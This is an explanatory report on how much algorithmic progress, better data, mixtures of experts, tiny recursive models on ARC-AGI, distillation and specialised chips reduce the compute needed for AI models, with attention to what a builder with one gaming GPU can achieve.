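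The other scale-dependent change Gundlach and colleagues identified was in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that developers should increase parameters and data in about equal proportion. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a developer following the Chinchilla rule could match the 50-billion-parameter model with 3.7 times less compute. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules work about equally well.

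This change cost nothing and needed no new kind of network. It also produced a model that takes less than an eighth of the compute to run, which may matter more than the training savings to someone with one GPU. But nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's rule, so the historical saving could be smaller.

The researchers then added everything up at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

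| Change | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 8.5 |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7× | 1.9 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360× | 11.7 |

Two changes account for 88% of the doublings. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be about 20×, less than the 32× from ten years of Moore's law.

Judging by the published fits, the total gain is the extra compute an LSTM would need to match a 2023 model. Nobody has ever trained an LSTM at that scale, so the gain is more a measure of what developers can now do than of money anyone saved.

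The total also depends heavily on extrapolation. The experiments took three days on eight GPUs from 2017, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers extended the curves to more than 100,000 times as much compute. Making the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, with the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, gives a total of 485× or 35,860×. Earlier versions of the paper gave other totals, including 6,930×, and an article by the research group Forethought quotes 21,400×. The two scale-dependent changes still make up most of the gain throughout the range the researchers tested.

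LSTMs may also be capable of better results than those measured, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and few did the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap between the two or change the exponent. That would shrink the historical gain, but it would also mean that people had overlooked an easy improvement to an old method for a decade.

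### How the baseline creates progress

If developers stopped inventing new algorithms and only trained larger and larger versions of one design, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, how fast would algorithms improve?

Gundlach and colleagues show that the estimated compute savings from better algorithms depend on which architecture is the baseline. For the same series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, the gain over LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year, because the Transformers' advantage increases with the size of the training run. The gain over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, would stay at 2×, because the researchers treat the benefit of using experts as constant.

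The compute used for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, and without that growth, much of the apparent algorithmic progress would not have occurred. If most of the measured growth in algorithmic efficiency came from bigger runs, a threefold yearly improvement doesn't imply that a fixed computer will train models three times as efficiently next year.

### Better data

Nearly all of these estimates combine the gains from better algorithms with the gains from better training data. An experiment in September 2026 measured the two separately for models trained with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The researchers chose one openly published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the 2019 dataset was about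 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 dataset was drawn from far more of the web and filtered with trained classifiers to pick out useful pages.

Better data gave a gain of 12.0×, and better model recipes gave 3.7×, which would multiply to 44×. But when the researchers measured the change from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair directly, they found a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. As in the ablations, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain.

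The result favors small builders in one way, since anyone can download a public dataset, but it may not hold for larger models. A small model benefits a lot from carefully chosen text because its capacity is limited, while a large one can learn from nearly everything. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a paper that found that filtering helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute, not filtering at all is best. The experiment also couldn't detect model changes that matter only in large models or long texts, and a benchmark of coding problems might have favored different data.

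This kind of progress also has a limit, because most of the datasets are different selections from the same collection of web pages, and people can select the best pages only once.

### Mixtures of experts

Forethought thinks Gundlach and colleagues understate how much of the gain from better algorithms depends on scale, because they assume that mixtures of experts give the same 2× gain at every scale. The experts are blocks of parameters, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token.

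For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models to measure the effect. For a fixed amount of arithmetic per token, performance kept improving as the share of experts in use fell, down to 0.8%, the lowest share they tried. The advantage over dense models grew with compute, and a formula fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP predicted that it would exceed 7× at 10²² FLOP.

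They then tested the prediction by training a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. This is better evidence than an extrapolation alone, but it covers only one design, at about the scale they had predicted for.

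*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this saving rises above 40× beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. The 40× figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, which used models of up to 3.7 billion parameters. An earlier study found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models disappears at large sizes, but it kept the amount of training data fixed. Krajewski and colleagues increased the data with model size and found that the advantage grew.

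The gain from mixtures of experts only doubles while compute grows 100,000-fold. By the fitted curves above, the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs would grow almost 90-fold over the same range. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), describes conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law rather than the exponents. So the gain from mixtures of experts probably depends on scale, but much less than the gain from switching to Transformers did.

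For someone with a single GPU, memory is usually a bigger problem than computation. At 16 bits per parameter, Ant Group's dense model takes up about 12 GB and fits on a gaming GPU with 24 GB. The mixture of experts needs less computation but takes up 35 GB, so it doesn't fit.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek designed V3 around the limits of its hardware, 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

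*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the hardware shaped the model's design. Training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the dense Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which use half the memory of 16-bit ones, and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data moved between them.

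Another change compresses the model's record of the text so far. The compressed record takes about 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB in the Llama model. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the total is 9 GB instead of 66 GB.

These savings also help people run the model. Zhao and colleagues report that a roughly $10,000 server with one consumer GPU can run the full model at almost 20 tokens a second. No consumer GPU can hold all 671 billion parameters, so most of them must be kept in the server's cheaper main memory. This works for a single user because each token needs only a small share of the parameters.

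DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That number leaves out earlier research and the experiments that tested the design, although people often quote it as the cost of developing the model. It also leaves out the cost of the company's other models, one of which DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason.

DeepSeek-V3 is the best example so far of insight making up for limited hardware, with performance comparable to leading closed models of 2024. But its hardware was limited only by the standards of large companies, and a single gaming GPU would need more than 1,200 years to do the same training. Josephson also points out that the ideas which helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

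### How fast progress has been

A 2026 review by Epoch AI, whose author also worked on the 22,000× estimate, finds most of the available evidence weak. Across the studies, the error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Some estimates come from drawing a line through a handful of models with similar scores. GPT-5, for example, appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models would imply a fivefold improvement every month, or 244 million-fold in a year.

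The statistical methods have problems too. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. According to the review, another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argues that this assumption could make their estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

Algorithmic progress appears faster when measured by benchmark scores than by text prediction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single scale of ability, based on their scores on 38 benchmarks, and found higher rates than the 2024 study. Epoch AI's review lists its main estimate as 6× a year, with a range of 2× to 50×. Developers can aim their training data at popular benchmarks, so some of the extra progress may not carry over to other tasks.

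The review's own best guess is about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. This includes gains from training after the model has learned to predict text. The review calls the number odd because it implies a million-fold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs aren't very different. It suggests that better data and scale-dependent gains each explain part of this, but leaves open whether the numbers add up.

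Some of the apparent gain also comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But most estimates leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

### A builder with one gaming GPU

At full speed, a good gaming GPU does about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. The lower estimate for a frontier training run was 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 57,000 times as much. If the compute needed for a fixed result kept falling at a steady rate, that run would eventually fit into one year on the gaming GPU:

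| Yearly gain | Basis | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | a contest to train a small model quickly, with data held fixed | 23 |
| 2.8× | Ho and colleagues | 11 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 5 |

Researchers measured only the 1.6× rate on models that a person with one GPU could train. The other two rates come mostly from larger models and may partly reflect growth in compute, so they could be far too optimistic for someone with one GPU. None of the three rates accounts for memory, and a model with trillions of parameters wouldn't fit on the GPU however little arithmetic its training took.

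Still, the Transformer has been very useful to people with modest hardware. The 20× gain from Gundlach and colleagues applies to runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a gaming GPU finishes in two minutes. By the same curves, a year-long run on that GPU would gain roughly 2,000×, more than half of the total gain at 2023 budgets.

The move from LSTMs to Transformers has improved the models of both small builders and large companies, but it has helped the large companies more. If both use LSTMs, a large company with 57,000 times as much compute as a small builder would have a model with about half the excess error. If both use Transformers, the large company's model has little more than a third of the small builder's excess error.

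None of this rules out a different kind of algorithm. The measurements cover changes that researchers found and adopted, nearly all of them within neural networks trained to predict text. Forethought argues that scale-dependence makes the past a worse guide, because each new level of compute may make different ideas worth using, and nobody knows how good those ideas will be. The Epoch AI review is more skeptical, arguing that if ideas with huge gains at fixed compute existed, someone would probably have found them already. But researchers who studied LSTMs before 2017 could have said the same. They tried many variations on the design, most of which helped little, and those results did not indicate what the Transformer would do.

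The fitted curves include a saving as large as the one Byrnes predicts. He starts from the largest models of 2022, which took around 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For an LSTM trained with that much compute, f(C) would be about 1,600, so a Transformer could match it with seven months of training on a gaming GPU. Byrnes is in effect predicting another change as important as the move from LSTMs to Transformers, starting from today's models. The 1,600 comes from extrapolating the LSTM curve by a factor of more than 10 million, so it may be badly wrong. And one change of that size since 2012 is not enough to estimate how often such changes happen.

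## What small models can and cannot do

If a much better learning algorithm exists, an early version might produce a small model that beats large ones. The best-known candidates solve ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019 along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored input and output grids, followed by a new input. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the matching output, correct in every cell, usually within two attempts. In one puzzle, each input has two panels separated by a gray column, and the output marks the cells that are filled in both panels. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old rules helps only a little, and solving the puzzles requires almost no knowledge of the world.

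ARC Prize, the organization that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, publishes some of the puzzles and keeps a "semi-private" set offline so that nobody can train on it. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder rules than the original ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids-and-answers format with unfamiliar environments that the AI has to explore. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the AI must work out the goal for itself and then plan how to reach it.

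### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model

In June 2025 Sapient, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million parameters, about 1/300 as many as the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples. A slow module meant for planning and a fast module meant for details take turns updating a shared internal state, then produce a draft answer. The model can feed its draft back in and refine it up to 16 times.

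Sapient trained HRM on 960 puzzles, and made up to 1,000 variants of each by rotating, flipping and recoloring the grids. The 960 included the example pairs, but not the answers, from the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. HRM scored 41% on those 400 puzzles. When ARC Prize tested it on semi-private puzzles, it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize then changed one part of HRM at a time to find the source of its score. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 percentage points, so the brain-inspired pair of modules explained little of the score. Allowing a single round of refinement added 13 points. Training only on the evaluation puzzles' own examples still gave 31%, so HRM had learned most of what it needed from those examples.

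The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, developed at Samsung, keeps the refinement and drops the second module. It is a single two-layer network, f, with 7 million parameters. It holds the question x, a draft answer y and a scratchpad z, and repeats two updates:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

The model runs this cycle three times in each of up to 16 improvement steps, so it can apply the same small network up to 336 times to one question. At two bytes per parameter, the network takes up 14 MB and fits in the fast memory on an RTX 4090's main chip, so the GPU can avoid most of the slow memory reads that limit larger models.

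TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1 it beat two language models of the time, OpenAI's o3-mini (34.5%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.0%). Making TRM bigger hurt its performance on hard Sudokus. When trained on only 1,000 puzzles, a two-layer version solved 87.4% and a four-layer version solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that with so little data a larger network memorizes the examples instead of learning the rule. Developers of language models seldom have this problem, because they have trillions of tokens to train on.

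Neither HRM nor TRM receives a puzzle's example pairs when it answers. It receives the new input and an ID for the puzzle, and it must have learned during training which rule belongs to that ID. TRM's accuracy fell from 40% to zero when Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues gave it blank or random IDs (*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, 2025). TRM stores 512 numbers for each ID, and each variant of a puzzle has its own ID. For 960 puzzles with 1,000 variants each, that is about 490 million numbers, 70 times the 7 million parameters in the network itself.

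Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that TRM gets only 29% if it answers each puzzle once. The other 11 points come from a vote among 1,000 variants. Refinement adds little at test time, since accuracy rises only from 38.3% after the first of the four steps TRM was trained to take to 40.5% after the last. ARC Prize similarly found that refinement in HRM mattered more during training than afterwards.

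CompressARC, which trains a fresh network on each puzzle and uses no other data, gets roughly 20 to 34% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. So a system can solve a fair share of these puzzles without a large network or a large dataset. But a system that has to train on each new puzzle needs compute for that training every time. ARC Prize's test of HRM cost $1.48 a puzzle, and TRM's training took about three days on four H100s, equivalent to around five months on one gaming GPU running at full speed.

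### BDH-CQ

In August 2026 the AI company Pathway announced a 150-million-parameter model that doesn't need retraining for each puzzle. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model reads the example pairs one after another, updating a memory as it goes. It then refines an internal state over several steps, using the memory each time, and turns the final state into a grid. A language model usually generates its reasoning as text, which requires a pass through the network for every token.

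Pathway trained BDH-CQ on private puzzles, the public ARC-AGI-1 training set and several large collections of similar puzzles, but not on the evaluation puzzles' examples. The model solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles (29.5%). Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on an H200, a data-center GPU, which comes to $0.0007 at $3 an hour.

Pathway compares this with GPT 5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model that scored 34.2% on its low setting for $0.04 a puzzle. OpenAI has since cut the price by 80%, so Luna now costs about 11 times as much as BDH-CQ. But in a comparison of effort settings, Engdahl and colleagues also report that BDH-CQ cost $0.00265 a puzzle on the same 118 puzzles, which would make Luna only three times as expensive. These comparisons also set the price OpenAI charges customers against the cost of renting hardware to run BDH-CQ. Pathway (2026) acknowledges that its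 model specializes in visual puzzles, whereas its rivals can do many other things. Even before the price cut, Luna cost a 37th as much per puzzle as HRM had, excluding what OpenAI spent on training.

Two of the paper's co-authors from outside Pathway reproduced the score, as did Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer who also backs the company. Nobody outside the company can check why the model works, because Pathway keeps the network's dimensions, update rules and training recipe secret. The paper's main results also don't include an ordinary transformer trained on the same puzzles, the kind of comparison that showed HRM's design to be less important than it had seemed.

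BDH-CQ showed some limits on new puzzles. It sorted up to five colored bars by height almost perfectly, but with eight bars it got 1 answer in 24 right. In a separate test of 160 puzzles with three questions each, it answered only one or two questions correctly on 52 puzzles, although a solver that had worked out a puzzle's rule should have answered all three.

### How far behind the tiny models are

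Large models have improved enormously on these puzzles since TRM beat some of them. The table combines the scores above with some from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 32% (semi-private) | 2% (semi-private) | – |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% (public) | 7.8% (public) | – |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 29.5% (public) | – | – |
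| Claude Haiku 5.5 | undisclosed | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | not listed | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 | undisclosed | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Haiku and Inkling Small are their developers' smaller models, though still far bigger than the tiny networks. They come close to the best model on ARC-AGI-1 but make almost no progress on ARC-AGI-3. They may catch up with time, because the record on that test was 7.8% until Anthropic's Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% in 2026, as The Decoder reported. The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between requests.

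Tiny recursive networks have had less success with harder puzzles. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) puts their scores on ARC-AGI-2 in the single or low double digits. The winner of the 2025 ARC Prize competition used a Tiny Recursive Model as one component of a larger system. That system scored 24% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but with the help of 266,000 artificial puzzles, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

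### How many facts fit in a parameter

Most jobs require more knowledge than a grid puzzle does. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on biographies of invented people to measure how much knowledge a model can store. They chose the facts at random, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. A fact with m equally likely values carries log₂(m) bits. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, each person's details come to about 48 bits. In a set of a million people, recording which names are in use adds about 7 bits per person.

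Models of many shapes and sizes could store about 2 bits per parameter, provided the training text stated each fact around 1,000 times. This gives a minimum size for a model that knows a given body of facts. If the facts contain K bits and each parameter holds c bits, then

N ≥ K / c

A million of these people amount to 55 million bits and need at least 27 million parameters, as many as HRM has. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters. The minimum rises quickly when conditions are worse:

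| How often each fact appears in training | Bits per parameter | Smallest model for 14 billion bits | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2 | 7 billion | 7 GB |
| 1,000 times, with parameters later cut to 4 bits | 0.7 | 20 billion | 10 GB |
| 100 times | 1 | 14 billion | 14 GB |
| 100 times, among seven times as much junk text | 0.05 | 280 billion | 280 GB |

The memory column assumes 8 bits per parameter except in the 4-bit row. Developers can cut the loss caused by junk data from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 by labeling good sources, for example by putting "wikipedia.org" in front of each Wikipedia passage.

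The 4-bit row matters to people with one gaming GPU, who often compress models to 4 bits per parameter to make them fit. A 24 GB card can hold 24 billion parameters at 8 bits each, which can store 48 billion bits of facts, or 48 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which can store only 34 billion. But Allen-Zhu and Li tested just one compression method, and others may lose less. These numbers all come from small models and artificial facts, and they don't account for the space that grammar and reasoning need. At 2 bits of facts per parameter, storing 10 GB, Byrnes's original limit for what an adult brain has learned, would take 40 billion parameters, too many to fit on that card at 8 bits each.

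Real models seem to follow the same rule. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on about 1,300 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Among 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in size. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that depends more on reasoning, scores for models of a given size rose by about 2 points a month.

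Li removed questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which probably makes the link between size and knowledge look tighter than it is. Removing them doesn't obviously explain why newer models showed no improvement. For mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number used for each token, so this design doesn't reduce the memory that facts require. Li also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize Wikidata, a public database of facts. At one byte each, those parameters would fill the memory of 42 gaming GPUs.

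### A small core that looks things up

A model doesn't have to memorize Wikidata if it can search it. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a "cognitive core" of a few billion parameters that trades encyclopedic knowledge for ability. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose much the same thing in *HRM-Text*, with a compact network for reasoning and a separate store for facts. Their evidence comes from a 1-billion-parameter language model built on HRM's design, which they trained in 46 hours on 16 H100s for about $1,500.

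On MATH, the competition problems discussed earlier with the forecasts, HRM-Text scored 56.2%. Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters and about 250 times the training compute, scored 40.0%. On MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects, HRM-Text scored 60.7% and Olmo 3 scored 65.8%. One would expect these results if reasoning took less space than facts, but Wang and colleagues haven't built the fact store.

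DeepMind built something closer to the full proposal in 2021. Its RETRO model had 7.5 billion parameters and retrieved passages from a database of 2 trillion tokens while generating text. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which is 23 times as large. Some of the gain came from copying, since the database contained passages very similar to the test text.

A small core model that looks up facts in a database still needs enough background knowledge to search for the right ones, however large the database is. Similarly, a doctor who has never heard of a disease won't think to search for it, even in a good medical library. Nobody knows how much background knowledge the core needs. If a few billion parameters can hold enough, the core would fit easily on a gaming GPU. It would also suit a chip with the model built into its circuits, because people could update the database without replacing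 the chip.

### Frontier performance on one gaming GPU

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models someone could run at home on a single gaming GPU, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. More recent estimates cover downloadable models of any size, and the best of those are much too big for one card. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed models by about three months, according to its *Open-weight models*. It later found that the gap had averaged four months since January 2026.

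If the single-GPU lag hasn't changed, a gaming PC in December 2026 can match the best models from some time between December 2025 and June 2026, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

Li's results also suggest caution about Epoch AI's comparison, which is based partly on GPQA Diamond, a test on which small models improve quickly without getting larger. But a model that fits on one card may never match today's largest models in knowledge of obscure facts unless it can look them up.

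Training such small models can still take a lot of compute. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 2B has 2 billion parameters and can run on a phone, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, its training took 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, equal to 165 years on a gaming GPU at full speed.

### Learning from a larger model

Through distillation, small models also benefit from compute that went into larger ones. Researchers call the small model the student and the model it imitates the teacher. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, but a teacher gives a probability for every token that could have come next. The student's training minimizes

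loss = −Σ p_teacher(token) × log p_student(token)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose a sentence begins "She put the cup on the" and the next word is "table". The text teaches the student "table" and nothing else. A teacher might give 60% to "table", 15% to "counter" and 10% to "shelf", so the student learns about several words from one example. Developers who can't see the teacher's probabilities have it write answers and worked solutions, and train the student on those.

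In January 2025, DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways to train a small model to reason. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, so the model had to discover good reasoning for itself. That copy solved 47.0% of the problems from a 2024 US mathematics competition. Another copy learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, and solved 72.6%. The small model was therefore capable of the better reasoning, but direct reinforcement learning at the scale DeepSeek tried didn't produce it.

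Distillation seems to be common, though companies don't always disclose it. Li looked for pairs of models that gave the same wrong answer to obscure questions, which independently trained models almost never do. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 was compared with four models from other companies. When ERNIE and one of these models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer between 36% and 50% of the time, depending on the model. That suggests Baidu trained ERNIE on text from several other models, although Li can't confirm this from the outside.

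HRM-Text's low price also depends on earlier spending. An ordinary transformer with the same parameter count, training data, objective and compute scored 48.4% on MATH, 8 points below HRM-Text but well above Qwen3.5 2B, which scored 34.2% with 432 times the compute. The new architecture therefore explains only part of the saving, and much of the rest comes from training on questions and answers instead of ordinary web text. One of the datasets, FLAN, includes training questions from standard benchmarks, so some of the training material resembles the tests.

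Other models wrote many of the answers in the training data. One of the mathematics datasets, OpenMathInstruct 2, consists largely of solutions by Llama 3.1 405B. Training that model on 15.6 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 38,000 times the compute Wang and colleagues used. BDH-CQ also used data written by language models, which created the puzzles in its ARC-Heavy collection from human examples.

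HRM, TRM and CompressARC had no such help, so their scores are evidence that scale was unnecessary for that part of ARC-AGI-1. For HRM-Text and the distilled Qwen model, the results show only that the finished skill fits in a small network. This limits how much hardware is needed to run the skill, but someone had to pay to train the teacher first. Training HRM-Text only on answers that people wrote would be a fairer test of its efficiency.

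The difference may not matter much to a person with one GPU. OpenMathInstruct 2 is free to download, and training another model on Llama's output doesn't add to what Meta spent on Llama. The difference matters more to someone trying to surpass the best existing models, because there is no better model whose output they can train on.

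## How specialised chips save money and energy, and what limits the saving

A chip designed for a small model could run it faster and with less energy than a gaming GPU. The possible improvement depends on how much energy the GPU spends on things other than useful arithmetic. GPU designers have been reducing that waste for years, so today's GPUs already have some of the savings people expect from specialised chips.

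### The energy cost of arithmetic and memory

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, gives the energy that common operations take on a chip with 45 nm circuits:

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 16-bit decimal numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit decimal numbers | 3.7 |
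| Read 32 bits from a small memory beside the arithmetic | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from a larger memory on the same chip | 50 |
| Read 32 bits from a separate memory chip | 640 |

Newer circuits use less energy, but the improvement is uneven. According to Cadence, a company that makes chip-design software, moving from 45 nm to 7 nm manufacturing cut the energy per operation by a factor of 2.6 on average. The energy needed to read on-chip memory fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4, while the energy needed to read separate memory chips fell by a factor of 6.3.

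*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 0.15 pJ for an operation on 16-bit numbers and 5 pJ for each bit read from separate memory. At those rates, the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples uses 0.64 joules to read its weights for each token and 0.0024 joules for the arithmetic. For a single user, a chip whose arithmetic used no energy would therefore save less than half a percent of the total.

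If 80 users share each reading of the weights, the same chip uses about 0.01 joules per token, a sixtieth as much. Memory still accounts for three-quarters of that energy. A specialised chip can therefore save much more energy per token for one person at home than for a busy data centre.

### Four ways to save energy

A programmable chip uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction before carrying it out. Dally gives the example of an ARM processor on which adding two 16-bit integers took 0.032 pJ but the whole instruction took 250 pJ. On a GPU the overhead is around 30 pJ, which is 20 times the energy of a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. Nvidia reduced this waste by adding instructions that each multiply two small matrices. The arithmetic in one of these instructions uses 110 to 160 pJ, so the overhead is 16 to 21% of the total. A chip with no instructions would therefore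 save at most about a fifth of the energy of the multiplication.

Chips save more when they use numbers with fewer bits. Multiplying and adding 8-bit integers takes a twentieth of the energy needed for 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the multiplier takes up a 27th of the area. The chip also has fewer bits to move. But a 4-bit number can have only 16 different values. Nvidia's researchers deal with this by dividing the numbers into groups of 16 to 64 and storing a separate scale for each group, so that even a group of tiny weights can use all 16 values.

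Nvidia's GPUs became about 1,000 times faster at inference arithmetic in ten years. Dally attributes a factor of 16 to using numbers with fewer bits, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2 to skipping zeros, and only 2.5 to better manufacturing. Most of the gain came from making GPUs more specialised. Much of that gain can't be repeated, because chips that have gone from 32 bits to 4 have little room to go lower. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, compressing a model's weights to 4 bits already removed most of its capacity to store facts.

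A third way to save energy is to use each number many times after reading it. Google's first TPU had a 256-by-256 grid of 65,536 multipliers. Each multiplier held one weight while the inputs moved across the grid, so one read supplied 256 multiplications. Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google reported in 2017 that the chip did 30 to 80 times as many operations per joule as the CPUs and GPUs of its generation. Those GPUs didn't yet have matrix instructions, and the gap has narrowed since.

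Designers can also put memory beside the arithmetic circuits. The usual on-chip memory, SRAM, needs six transistors per bit, so holding 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each would take 192 billion transistors, about twice as many as Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming GPU has. Cerebras, a chip company, makes room for more SRAM by building one chip from a whole wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* puts the chip's power consumption at 15 kW.

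### From GPUs to chips for one model

These savings lead to a range of designs, from the most flexible to the least:

| Design | What the circuits fix | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, such as Nvidia's H100 | multiplication of small matrices, alongside general-purpose circuits | almost any algorithm |
| Tensor processor, such as Google's TPU | a large matrix-multiplication grid and the flow of data through it | most neural networks |
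| Chip for one architecture, such as Etched's Sohu | the operations of a transformer | the transformer's size and weights |
| Chip for one model, such as Taalas's HC1 | the operations and nearly all the weights | small adjustments to the model |

For some tasks, a dedicated chip is far more efficient than a programmable one. Stanford CS149 (2025), a course on parallel computing, uses 2010 results for the fast Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing. A dedicated chip matched the performance of a CPU core with about a hundredth of the power and a thousandth of the area. GPU cores were 5 to 7 times as area-efficient as CPU cores, so the dedicated chip was still more than 100 times as area-efficient as a GPU core. The potential gain is smaller for neural networks because GPUs now have circuits for the operation that these networks mostly perform.

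A test chip that Nvidia built for running transformers gives a rough idea of how much more energy specialisation could save. It did 95.6 trillion operations per joule, compared with Dally's figure of 9 trillion for the H100. But the test chip measured only 0.153 mm² and reached that figure using 4-bit numbers, a very low voltage and inputs that were half zeros, while the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers. A full-size product would probably have a much smaller advantage.

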